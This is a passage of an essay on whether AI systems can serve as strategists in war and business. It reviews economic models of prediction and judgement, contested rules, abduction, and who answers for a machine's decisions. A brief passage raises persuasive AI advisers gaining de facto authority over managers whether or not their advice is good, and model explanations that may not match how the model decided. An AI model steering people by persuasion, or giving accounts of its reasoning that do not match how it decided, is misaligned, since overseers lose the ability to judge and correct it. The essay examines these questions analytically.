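In a 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether good data are plentiful and whether someone can define a good result in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

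The risky case is a weapon with a clear goal but poor information, which may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Strategy falls where data are scarce and people disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay derived this table from the two conditions without testing any system on the tasks, so it is best read as a prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner similarly expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but doesn't expect leaders to be able to rely on it for judgement. Lindsay adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI has developed under the rule of law, which war largely lacks.

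One consequence of the complement argument for war is that armies become more complicated. If a commander can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation, a single judgement can govern thousands of machine decisions, and power moves to the top. Otherwise, people further down the ranks have to exercise judgement too. Goldfarb and Lindsay recall the "strategic corporal", General Charles Krulak's term for a junior soldier whose small decisions have large political effects. A corporal with AI tools would have to check whether the data behind a prediction were reliable, decide whether acting on it served the mission, and perhaps repair the software too. Many more people would then have a say in decisions, and could block them or steer them towards their own office's interests.

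The other consequence is that data and judgement become targets. An enemy can feed false data to AI systems, spread disinformation among voters or try to split an alliance. It can also change the problem ministers face. If the cabinet's system is good at forecasting what warships will do, the rival could fill the strait with fishing boats crewed by civilians. The forecast about warships might still be accurate, but ministers would have to decide whether to ram civilian boats. For reasons like these, Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will bring quick, decisive robot wars and think it may bring long, indecisive ones.

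Attacks on judgement could also push governments towards automation, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion. If disinformation leaves ministers divided and slow to decide, a machine with fixed payoffs may look steadier than they do. Whether it is steadier depends on whether the enemy can work out and exploit those payoffs.

### An AI strategist that needs little authority

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks what would happen if a machine were an organisation's strategist. Gans uses the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". This is narrower than Smith's definition, since it mentions neither rivals nor political aims, but it suits a company whose departments need to coordinate.

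In Gans's model several managers each make one decision. The company earns more when a decision suits conditions outside and when the decisions fit one another. A strategist, human or AI, studies one of the decisions and forms a view. Three things then determine how much good the strategist does:

- Confidence is the chance that a view about the best choice is right, written νS for the strategist and νM for the manager.
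- Agreement, written ρ, is the chance that the manager follows the strategist's advice.
- A strategist with control can impose a choice. One with only influence can announce a view and hope.

With control, the decision is right with probability νS. With influence alone, it is right with probability ρνS + (1 − ρ)νM, because the manager follows the advice some of the time and otherwise goes their own way. Leaving aside how well the decisions fit together, control therefore raises the chance of a right decision by

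(1 − ρ)(νS − νM)

Gans gives illustrative figures for two decisions. For organising a supply chain, where records are plentiful, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. Giving the AI formal authority to decide raises the chance of a right decision from 88.5% to 90%. For entering a new market, where there is little precedent, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, and the manager follows the advice only 40% of the time. Formal authority then raises the chance from 64% to 70%, a gain four times as large. Formal authority therefore adds least where the AI's analysis is best, because managers there already follow most of its advice.

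The need for control first rises and then falls as data improve. With very little data, the AI adds almost nothing to what the manager already knows, so νS − νM is close to zero and there is nothing worth imposing. With abundant data, ρ approaches 1 and the manager agrees with the AI anyway. Control is worth most in between, when the AI has begun to detect things that people don't yet believe. Gans suggests giving an AI strategist formal control in this middle range, under human oversight, and reducing that control as the AI becomes more credible.

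Gans presents this as a guide to organisational design, but it can also be read as an account of how effective authority shifts from managers to machines. A manager who follows a machine's advice 85% of the time keeps the right to refuse it but seldom does. Gans writes that a successful AI strategist works itself out of formal authority. On this reading, formal authority becomes unnecessary because managers usually follow the AI's advice anyway.

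In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues reach a related result by assuming that attention is limited. The more decisions a person has formal authority over, the less well they judge each one. The best policy is therefore to supervise the decisions where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some that the person would have made better. When decisions that need judgement become more common, the person should supervise a smaller range of them in order to judge those well. Judgement can therefore become more valuable even as people apply it to a narrower range of decisions.

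Gans's conclusions about AI depend on the stated assumption that machines are strong where data are rich and weak where decisions call for intuition and subjective evaluation. Gans illustrates this with Data, the android in *Star Trek* whose crew distrusts its orders because it doesn't explain them, but concedes that the contrast "lacks foundation" and extrapolates from stereotypes. The algebra would work equally well with the opposite assumption. Language models can already explain a recommendation at any length to every manager at once, so managers might come to agree with them often, even where data are poor. A persuasive machine would then need little formal authority anywhere, whether or not its advice was good.

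### Intelligence, facts and values

Smith makes a broader case for judgement that doesn't depend on prices. Gathering information, comparing evidence and imagining alternatives used to take experts, institutions and time, but AI now does much of this quickly for almost anyone. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine that an impressive assessment may therefore stop being a sign of strategic expertise, since someone without that expertise can produce one with a good AI system. Judgement is different from intelligence in this sense, which is the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information. If every cabinet has plenty of this intelligence, how it uses the analysis will matter more.

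Smith leaves open whether AI can only assist judgement or might one day exercise it. This is more careful than the slogan that machines calculate and people judge, but it also means distinguishing calculation from judgement can't settle who will have each ability.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) separates decisions based on fact from those based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so patients should want the more accurate diagnostician, human or machine. Questions such as what immigration policy a country should have, or whether one neighbour's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet, have no factual answer. Schneier expects people to keep making these value judgements, while machines perhaps apply the rules people have settled on and send the hard cases back.

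Schneier's distinction between factual questions and ethical or political ones is clear for the tumour, but most strategic decisions involve both. Whether the rival will escalate is a factual question, though no record contains the answer. How bad escalation would be is also partly factual, since it depends on how many people would die. One reader replied to Schneier that people once thought only humans could play grandmaster chess too, and asked what should happen when somebody claims that a system is better at some ethical or political matter. Schneier's distinction is a reason to refuse to let the system decide only if "better" has no meaning in such matters. Most people think it does have meaning, since they believe some leaders have better political judgement than others.

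Writers also use "judgement" for skills that look more like prediction. *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) describes a student who uses AI to write a logical and well-organised recommendation for a vaccination campaign. The campaign would almost certainly fail, because the recommendation overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. Turekian and colleagues call this a failure of contextual judgement, but the student and the AI made a wrong prediction about whether the campaign would work, rather than weighing the outcomes wrongly. A system with better local information might have seen the problem. If much of what people admire as judgement is knowledge of this kind, machines could take over a good deal of it without choosing an aim. Turekian and colleagues also worry that AI may weaken the system that has produced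 human judgement. If it does, people could be losing the skill just as it becomes more valuable.

### Whether machines can learn payoffs

The most serious objection to the economists' argument, which Agrawal and colleagues raised themselves in 2018, is that payoffs may be predictable too. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gains data about when such costs arise. With enough of this data, it can predict them and stop recommending the risky action in similar cases, so prediction replaces the person's judgement.

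A minister's decisions about the convoy could show how bad the minister thinks escalation would be. Suppose the minister agrees to sail when the forecast chance of escalation is 0.10 and refuses when it is 0.15. If success is worth +10 and holding back is worth 0, the minister must value escalation at between about −90 and −57. A few more decisions, or a few questions about imaginary convoys, would narrow the range. AI companies already use a similar method when they train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. A program infers from those choices how to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well.

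Choices can mislead us about what a decision-maker values. A minister who refuses to send ships when the forecast chance of escalation is 0.10 may value escalation at −120, or may value it at −40 but privately believe its chance is 0.25. Asking the minister can show which explanation is right if the answers are frank, but politicians have reasons not to say how many sailors' lives a strait is worth.

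A machine must also learn its payoffs from particular people. If it averages payoffs of −40 and −120 for escalation, it will value escalation at −80 and sailing at +1, and send the convoy against the cautious minister's wishes. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that once people decide how to combine society's values, there probably is an objectively best answer, and that AI might find it more easily than people. This may be right, but deciding how to combine the values determines whose wishes are overridden, and the cabinet still makes that decision if it asks a machine to average.

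Agrawal and colleagues list three limits on learning judgement from people: rare events, privacy, and workers who sabotage the training of their replacements. The limit on rare events now looks weaker than it did in 2018. A system that could learn only from one cabinet's crises would need centuries to get enough examples, but language models learn from a vast amount of writing about war, risk and loss. They can produce a plausible payoff for almost any outcome, though it may not match the value a particular cabinet would assign. Privacy remains a strong limit because governments keep their most important deliberations secret.

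Defenders of human judgement can reply that people choose and revise their goals as well as discover them. The 2019 model leaves this out. It assumes that payoffs exist before anyone thinks about them and that thinking reveals them. If so, a machine might find them too. But a cabinet may enter a crisis demanding sovereignty over the strait, receive an offer of joint patrols, and decide that safe passage is all it needs. The cabinet's records from the week before would not have contained that preference.

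Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, applies this argument to the bargaining model of war, in which two states divide something they both want and each can fight if it dislikes the offer. The outcome depends on their power, the costs of war, what they demand and how uncertain they are about these things. AI might increase a state's power or reduce its costs, but somebody still has to decide what to demand, and Lindsay thinks AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for. The stakes can also change. Lindsay suggests that AI may make Taiwan more important to the United States, because Taiwan makes the chips that AI needs. A system trained on what American leaders said about the island in the 1990s would not account for this.

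The Taiwan example supports the reply less than it first appears to. American leaders who value the island more because of its chips may have found a new means to the same deeper aims, such as security and prosperity. A machine with enough information could follow that reasoning. The reply is stronger when deeper aims conflict and people haven't yet decided between them, as when a cabinet must weigh sailors' lives against the principle of free navigation. A machine might predict even that decision, perhaps very accurately. But the prediction doesn't give ministers a reason to decide that way, and if they read it and dislike what it implies about them, they can decide otherwise.

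None of this shows that people choose ends well. Agrawal and colleagues note that human judgement has well-known biases, and that having less of it might improve many decisions. That objection holds for recurring decisions, such as how close an escort may let a patrol boat come, where a machine that has learned the payoffs could be more consistent than tired officers. For decisions about what a war is for, a machine can learn from past choices what people have wanted so far. If it also determines what they should want next, a cabinet that adopts the new aim without examining it has delegated the choice of ends as well as the prediction.

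## The case that strategy has no agreed rules for a machine to master

In the economists' formula for a decision, someone lists the possible actions and the possible states of the world, then assigns payoffs and probabilities to them. Other writers doubt that strategists ever have such lists. The rules of chess supply these lists, but governments at war dispute what belongs on them. A machine that learns by playing a game millions of times needs the game to stay the same.

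The rules of chess settle at least five things before the first move that nobody has settled in the convoy dispute.

| | Chess | The dispute over the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Who is playing | Two players, known in advance | Two governments at first, but either can bring in allies, and shipowners or insurers may act for themselves |
| Which moves are allowed | Both players know every legal move | The governments disagree about whether a warship may enter without permission |
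| The current position | Both players see the whole board | Each side hides some of its forces, and they may disagree about whether a fishing boat is civilian |
| When it ends | Checkmate, resignation or a draw | A quiet month may be a settlement or a pause |
| The score | 1, ½ or 0 | Each government keeps its own score and can revise it, so both may claim to have won |

Napoleon discovered in 1812 that the two sides in a war may disagree about when it is over. His army fought the Russians at Borodino and occupied Moscow, where he waited about five weeks for the tsar to ask for peace. In earlier campaigns, rulers had come to terms after such losses. The tsar didn't, and Napoleon lost most of his army on the way home. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, recalls Tolstoy's account of this campaign. Tolstoy's Napoleon keeps complaining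 that the Russians are breaking the rules of war, "as if there were any rules for killing people". Lipsky thinks AI models are prone to the same error, because they find patterns and extend them.

Tolstoy's remark goes too far. As Lindsay points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, no war is completely unconstrained, and enemies coordinated with each other in some ways even during the world wars. Strategy has plenty of rules, but the argument depends only on the narrower claim that rivals often disagree about the rules that matter most to them.

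### Hidden information, unknown rules, changing rules and contested rules

A contest can differ from chess in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- **Hidden information.** The players know the rules but can't see everything. The rival may have laid mines in the strait. Stratego has hidden information too, and a program has mastered it.
- **Unknown rules.** There is a fact about how things work that a player hasn't discovered. The rival's captains may have orders to fire on any ship that comes within two miles. A spy could steal the orders, or cautious probing could reveal them.
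- **Changing rules.** The rules will be different next month, but everybody accepts the change. A new treaty might require ten days' notice before warships pass. An AI system would need a copy of the treaty and perhaps some retraining.
- **Contested rules.** The parties disagree about which rules apply. The rival declares the strait its own waters and says ships must ask permission, while the cabinet says the strait is open to everyone. No spy can steal the answer, because no answer exists that both governments accept.

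Stratego tests how well an AI system handles hidden information, and games it must work out for itself test how well it handles unknown rules, but neither provides much evidence about how it would handle contested rules.

When rules are contested, each action also affects what the rules become. Suppose a rival state claims that ships need its permission to pass, and a cabinet must decide whether to ask before sending a convoy. If the convoy sails unannounced and the rival lets it pass, the rival's claim looks weaker. If the cabinet asks and receives permission, the ships are safer, but the cabinet has gone some way towards accepting the claim. Suppose also that an AI system estimates that 99% of ships would arrive undamaged with permission and 90% without it. If instructed to maximise safe arrivals, it would recommend asking. Following that advice could lose the cabinet the dispute even if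 the forecast were accurate.

The cabinet might add the legal claim to the system's score, but it would have to decide how much one peaceful passage was worth as a precedent. That depends on how other governments interpret the passage, and the rival will tell them to interpret it differently. If both sides accepted an international court, the dispute would become more like a case of unknown rules, because there would eventually be an answer that lawyers or machines could try to predict. But the rival can refuse to appear in court or ignore the ruling.

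### Nomic

*Nomic*, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, is closer to this situation than chess is because players change the rules as they play. They start with 29 rules. On each turn, a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player rolls a die and adds the result to their score. Changes need a unanimous vote at first, but after two rounds a simple majority is enough unless the players have decided otherwise. The first player to reach 100 points wins.

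Sixteen of the rules have extra protection, and players can amend them only after voting unanimously to remove it. No rule is permanently protected, so players can abolish the die, change how they earn points, take away somebody's vote, or even repeal the rule that players must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this last rule ought to be permanent. Suber thought the letter missed the point of the game, and that players who repeal the rule deserve the consequences.

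Training a program to play well under the first 29 rules might be useless a few turns later. Changing rules make it harder to train a machine by repeated play, but a language model could still take part. It could read the current rules, propose an amendment, argue for it and guess how the others would vote.

Nomic also has a procedure for settling arguments. If players disagree about whether a move is legal, the player who took the previous turn becomes the Judge, and the others can overrule the Judge only by a unanimous vote. If nobody can determine whether a move is legal, the first player who can't complete a turn wins. Any player may forfeit instead of continuing, and no penalty can be worse than losing. The convoy dispute has no Judge whom both governments must obey, and people who live beside the strait can't forfeit. Nomic's rules can change a great deal while players still agree on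 how to change them, but they become fully contested when some players stop accepting the Judge.

Suber's advice to people who use computers to run the game also applies to governments. A program that keeps the rule book may need one exact reading of an ambiguous rule, and Suber warns that a programmer who simply picks one has unintentionally usurped the Judge's power. Software that counts "incursions" into the strait also needs someone to choose a boundary. It will record the convoy as an intruder if its charts show the rival's boundary, or the patrol boats as interfering if they show the cabinet's. A minister reading the totals might never learn that an engineer had chosen between the two governments' positions.

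### Stable institutions and the performance of AI

Lindsay explains why AI might do well in business and badly in war even when the same company builds both systems. He uses "institutions" to mean the rules people make so they can act together, and the technical standards and equipment that support those rules. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because it has standard maps, records of earlier trips and a dependable way to collect payment, and because the driver and passenger agree on where the car is going. Most of this was in place before the company wrote any software.

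War damages these supports, partly because enemies try to corrupt each other's data and divide each other's leaders. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful where military work is most bureaucratic, and least useful where the parties have no shared institutions.

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions first. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas recalled programmers flying to navy ships by helicopter to do so. But a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

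Parnas was criticising an older kind of software, but the enemy's freedom to change the problem hasn't gone away. Lindsay makes a similar point about machine learning with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit it. Four concern what a system can learn from:

- The inputs and outputs are well defined.
- There are large sets of examples.
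- There is clear feedback on a clear goal.
- The thing to be learned doesn't change quickly.

The other four concern the work itself:

- It needs no long chains of reasoning from common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of each decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- It needs no special physical skill.

War does badly on nearly all of them, though Lindsay grants that armies put up with many mistakes.

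Part of this list has become outdated since 2023. Language models now reason at length from background knowledge and explain their answers, even if Hill and Blair are right that the explanations may not match how the models reached those answers. The conditions that describe war are less dated. A language model's broad knowledge doesn't give a cabinet a clear measure of success or stop a rival from changing its plans.

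Lindsay's argument also suggests that some kinds of strategy will be more open to machines than others. Two competing supermarket chains accept the same currency, courts and accounting rules, and both can measure their profits every quarter. Contested rules are therefore less of an obstacle there than in a war over a border. Businesses do face them, as when ride-hailing companies entered many cities before regulators had decided whether they were taxi firms, but for most companies such disputes are only occasional.

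### Problems that nobody can state in advance

Disagreement about the rules often begins with disagreement about what the problem is. In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber described "wicked problems", which have no definitive formulation. Their list of characteristics, reproduced by the arts and research group FoAM, shows that these problems lack several things chess players can take for granted. There is no rule for when to stop working on a wicked problem, no final test of a solution, and no well-described set of permissible operations to choose from. Each attempt matters because planners can't learn by trial and error, and every such problem is essentially unique.

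One minister might see the convoy crisis as a dispute about maritime law and want to take it to court. Another might see a danger to fuel supplies and want pipelines and reserves. A third might see an attempt by the rival's leaders to look strong at home and want to make an offer that lets them save face. How ministers describe the crisis largely determines how they respond. An AI system asked only to "find the safest way through the strait" is unlikely to recommend a pipeline.

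But a language model can also describe the problem when asked, and it may offer more descriptions than tired ministers would. Rittel and Webber were writing about human planners, whose training in well-defined problems had served them poorly in social policy. Their list shows why professionals find such problems hard, but it gives no reason to think that people are especially able to solve them.

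People who argue that great commanders don't follow formulas usually cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In *On War* (1832), he wrote that "talent and genius operate outside the rules" and pitied the soldier who had to crawl among scraps of rules that genius could ignore. A rival tradition comes from the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of AI research, describes Clausewitz as treating tactics as an art and Jomini as leaning towards a science. It places today's German military closer to Clausewitz and the American one closer to Jomini.

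Clausewitz had more respect for rules than the line about genius suggests. In passages that Lindsay quotes, *On War* praises routine for making leadership quick and reliable, and compares war to a stand of mature trees, each of which needs a different use of the axe. These passages support automating a good deal of routine work, but they leave open who or what might have talent. A machine that wins by methods found in no manual would also be operating outside the rules, and Clausewitz's only evidence that such talent belonged to people was that nothing else had ever commanded an army.

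### Induction and abduction

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, offer a reason to think that machines can't have this talent. They call predictions that AI will make or assist command decisions "dangerously wrong", and they mean tactical decisions as well as strategic ones. Their argument has five steps:

1. The AI that exists is machine learning. A "general" AI that could think about anything belongs to science fiction.
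2. Machine learning works by induction, which means generalising from past cases to new ones.
3. Command in war requires abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising fact to the explanation that would best account for it.
4. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other.
5. More data and more computing power give a machine more induction, so they can't make it a commander.

Suppose the rival's patrol boats have followed every convoy for a year, and one morning they are gone. A planner using induction would see that ships nearly always got through on earlier mornings with few patrol boats, and conclude that this is a good day to sail. A planner using abduction would first ask why the boats had left. They might be on exercise elsewhere or short of fuel, or the rival might have laid mines and moved its own vessels out of the way. *Awareness*, a paper on decision-making, describes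 abduction as starting from a few significant facts instead of a huge collection of data, much as doctors do in diagnosis and detectives do in solving a crime.

Abduction involves thinking of explanations and then choosing between them. Choosing can be a matter of calculation. Say the staff consider only two explanations for the missing boats, an exercise at 70% and a fuel shortage at 30%. They then learn that the rival's own tankers have also stayed in port. They think this would happen 5% of the time during an exercise and 10% of the time during a fuel shortage. Multiplying each starting estimate by the chance of the new evidence gives

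exercise: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

fuel shortage: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030

so the exercise is now about 54% likely and the shortage about 46%. Neither explanation gives the cabinet a strong reason to keep its ships at home.

Now suppose somebody had suggested mines at the start, and the staff had given the idea a 5% chance, reducing the exercise to 66.5% and the fuel shortage to 28.5%. Tankers would stay away from a minefield perhaps 90% of the time. The same calculation gives

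exercise: 0.665 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033

fuel shortage: 0.285 × 0.10 ≈ 0.029

mines: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

and mines become the likeliest explanation, at about 42%. In the two-explanation version their probability was zero, and no further evidence could have raised it, because mines weren't on the list. This is the sense in which more data can't turn induction into abduction. If a system only updates a fixed list of explanations, a better sensor won't add a new one.

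Hunter and Bowen are right about such systems, but their second and fourth steps don't show that every machine-learning system works this way. A program can learn from examples and then do more than compare new cases with old ones. Programs that learned board games from finished games or self-play also search through possible moves in positions that weren't in their training. People learn from experience to make diagnoses and solve crimes, and nobody concludes that they can only perform induction. A language model asked why patrol boats might vanish can suggest mines, because naval histories often mention them. Even if this is recall, a naval officer who thinks of mines has usually read about them too.

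Hunter and Bowen finished revising the article in 2023. They relied on the writer Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI* for the claim that no known research programme could lead to general AI. That claim rules out in advance the systems most likely to challenge their argument, and it is much harder to defend in late 2026.

In a note to their article, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify for military AI. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. They cite a proof that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering can arrange the cards to imitate any computer, so no program can work out the winner from every position. War is surely no easier to calculate than a card game with printed rules. But people win games of Magic without being able to work out the winner from every position, and chess engines beat every human without having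 solved chess. A machine strategist would only need to make better decisions than the people it replaced, which undecidability doesn't prevent.

*Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study by Pfaff (2026), gives another reason not to assign one kind of reasoning to machines and the other to people. It describes AI-enabled command systems as redistributing thinking across a network of people and machines instead of simply speeding up the old process. A program there could list thirty explanations for the missing boats, an officer could strike out twenty-five, and a drone could look for evidence of the rest. It would be hard to say which of them had done the abductive reasoning. Pfaff still wants such systems to encourage critical inquiry and preserve human responsibility.

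### Acting on a theory before the data support it

While Hunter and Bowen ask how a commander explains something that has happened, Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, ask how people come to believe in something that hasn't happened yet. They disagree with scholars who expect AI to replace human decision-making under uncertainty, and argue that AI predicts from data whereas people can reason from a theory of cause and effect. People can therefore hold beliefs that the existing data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call a data–belief asymmetry. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

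Attempts at powered flight before 1903 had failed, and a forecast based on that record would have discouraged the Wright brothers from trying. The brothers had a theory of what earlier machines lacked, especially a way for the pilot to control them, and they built gliders and a wind tunnel to get measurements that nobody had. Felin and Holweg argue more generally that a causal theory lets people intervene in the world and run directed experiments that generate new data.

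Strategists often act on beliefs that past evidence doesn't support. A minister may believe that a rival state's leaders want recognition more than control of a strait, and would drop their claim to it if the two navies ran a joint rescue service. No past case supports this belief, because nobody has offered such a service. The government can find out only by making the offer, which may change what the rival wants. A system that recommends whatever has worked before would have no basis for suggesting the offer.

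However, people remember the aviation pioneers who were right. Samuel Langley also had a theory, and money from the US War Department, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. Napoleon was also acting on a theory in Moscow. Believing something against the evidence is useful only if the believer can discover a mistake before it becomes ruinous. A glider that doesn't work comes down at once, usually from a low height, but an unanswered peace offer might mean that the theory was wrong, that the offer was too small, or that the rival's leaders are still arguing about it.

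Whether AI can form such theories is also in dispute. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, an essay on a personal website, rejects the claim that AI models are inherently incapable of forming them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, but treats a yes-or-no answer to its title as too simple. It separates the mental tasks involved in strategy from the discretion organisations give to AI. Adoption will then depend partly on whether anyone can verify AI's strategic work. Verification seems a more useful place to look for the limit than the difference between data and theory.

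### What survives the replies

The claim that machines can only extend old patterns has become very hard to defend since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If a machine can do this, the lack of a precedent alone can't keep it from having a new strategic idea about a strait.

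Mathematics does have agreed rules, though. OpenAI also released a version of the proof that a program called Lean can check line by line, and mathematicians who dislike the result have to accept it unless they can find an error. A system working on a proof can try thousands of bad ideas and discard them with little loss. The cabinet has nothing like Lean for its convoy plan. It can ask for a thousand plans, but it can't test each one by sailing a convoy, and the rival won't cooperate in judging the results.

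The same difficulty affects human strategists. Lipsky concedes that human commanders make all the same mistakes as the machines, and thinks the added danger is that people are willing to defer to software. People can improve when they make many similar decisions and quickly see the results. But a prime minister may face two or three major crises in a career, and may never find out whether a different choice would have gone better.

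Suppose one adviser is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions about crises, and another is only guessing. Even if every answer eventually became clear, a government would need about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the first adviser's skill with the usual statistical test, in which a guesser has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing skilled. At one crisis a year, that would take 150 years. Governments can't wait that long to assess an AI system, but they have never assessed their generals that way either, so much of what passes for proven strategic talent may be luck.

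If strategy has no agreed score at all, there is no basis for saying that either people or machines are better at it. Defenders of human judgement sometimes dismiss a machine's record because there is no score, yet still trust a famous general's. They need to apply the same standard to both. In practice there is usually a partial score. Most people would agree that a cabinet that loses the strait, the ships and its allies has done badly, even if they can't agree on how to rank several less disastrous results. Both machines and people could therefore earn some trust by avoiding plain disasters.

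The argument that machines can never perform abduction therefore fails, or at least lacks good support. But where the rules are contested, strategy lacks the fixed rules and undisputed results that helped machines surpass people at chess. A system might still become an excellent strategist by applying what it learned from history, mathematics and ordinary conversation, but people would have much less evidence that it had. This more modest argument is strongest in wars and crises in which the parties reject each other's claims, and weaker in markets, where competitors mostly accept the same laws and can compare their profits.

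## The case that someone must answer for the decision

Suppose a cabinet has an AI system that everyone knows to be an excellent strategist. The cabinet lets it decide about the convoy, it issues the sailing order, and forty sailors die in the strait. Their families want to know why, and parliament wants to question whoever decided. Some opponents of AI strategists think the machine should not have made this decision even if no better one was available. Their argument has four steps:

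1. Strategic decisions bind people who had no part in making them, and can cost some of them their lives.
2. Those people have a right to someone who can explain the decision and who will bear consequences if the explanation is poor.
3. A machine can't be that someone.
4. So a person must make the decision.

This argument doesn't depend on people deciding better than machines, so better forecasts and plans from AI can't refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that whoever answers for a decision must also make it. People often answer for things that others decided, as a minister does for a junior official's mistake. Even if a person must answer for sending a convoy, a machine might still choose whether to send it.

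Accountability means explaining a decision and bearing its consequences, and a machine can do the first more easily than the second. A language model can answer a committee's questions for days, but, as Hill and Blair warn, its account may not match how it reached the answer. Ministers' memoirs have the same fault. After a disaster, engineers can retrain or delete a system, which may prevent the next mistake better than sacking a minister would. But nobody knows whether deletion is a loss to a machine, as disgrace is to a minister, and bereaved families might not regard it as one. Fear of disgrace also gives a minister a reason to read the papers before signing.

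### The IBM training page

People who make this argument often share a photograph of a typed page, supposedly from IBM training in 1979. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision.

The page's origin is uncertain. According to Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), the image probably first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted it and said it came from internal IBM training. The user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and couldn't find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the evidence is one photograph and its owner's account, and nothing shows that it was ever company policy.

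Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a better-documented warning in 1960. The political theorist Elke Schwarz recounts in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* that Wiener feared disaster if governments replaced human decisions in war and politics with computation, because machines and people reason so differently and at such different speeds. Better machines might meet his objection, but the objection on the IBM page would apply even to a perfect machine.

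The page's argument leaves out the manager who hands the decision to the computer. In 1979 that manager could usually have read the program's rules beforehand, and could fairly take the blame for them. When a program learns its own rules, they are harder to read beforehand, and it is harder to blame the manager fairly.

### Who is to blame when a machine has learned

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine don't write its behaviour line by line, and its operators can't predict what it will do after further learning, so neither group has the control that would justify blaming them. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept this responsibility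 gap.

Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered, and asks whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system could behave unpredictably. The officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose this target. The machine chose it, but Sparrow thinks we can't punish something that can't suffer. Since he also holds that nobody can fight justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths, it follows that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

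Military officers have a way to keep a person answerable for what a machine does, at least when the system is narrow. Lord Houghton, a former head of Britain's armed forces, told a House of Lords committee that a commander can't delegate legal or moral responsibility to a machine, but can use judgement in "permitting automaticity" (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The commander then answers for having permitted it. This works as long as testing has shown the commander the system's "envelope of lethality", the limits of the damage it might do. A warship's missile defence has fairly clear limits because it fires at fast objects approaching the ship. The historian Lawrence Freedman, also giving evidence, agreed and added that people are more likely to stay in control when they set a machine a narrow problem.

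No test can establish the worst outcome that an AI strategic adviser's recommendation could lead to. A recommendation to sail might result in a quiet passage or a war. A prime minister who hands the decision to the AI can still deserve blame for gambling recklessly. But that is different from being responsible for choosing a war for particular reasons, and the families wanted to hear those reasons.

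Some writers would close the responsibility gap by appointing someone to answer for a machine's decisions. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes this for AI that shapes decisions to go to war, since the machine can't bear responsibility itself. The proposal relies on bodies set up to oversee AI. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, would assign named accountability roles and have auditors test systems against benchmarks that developers haven't seen. Chateigner examines how such measures would have changed eight real cases between 1988 and 2025, and finds that each measure addresses some kind of failure but none is enough alone.

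Naming a responsible person beforehand settles who must appear before an inquiry if the decision causes harm. It also gives that person a reason to demand tests, records and the power to refuse. But blaming them is still unfair if they had no real chance to prevent the harm, and an organisation might choose a junior officer for the role because someone junior is easy to replace.

### Blame and the nearest operator

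After most accidents, somebody gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines who that tends to be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

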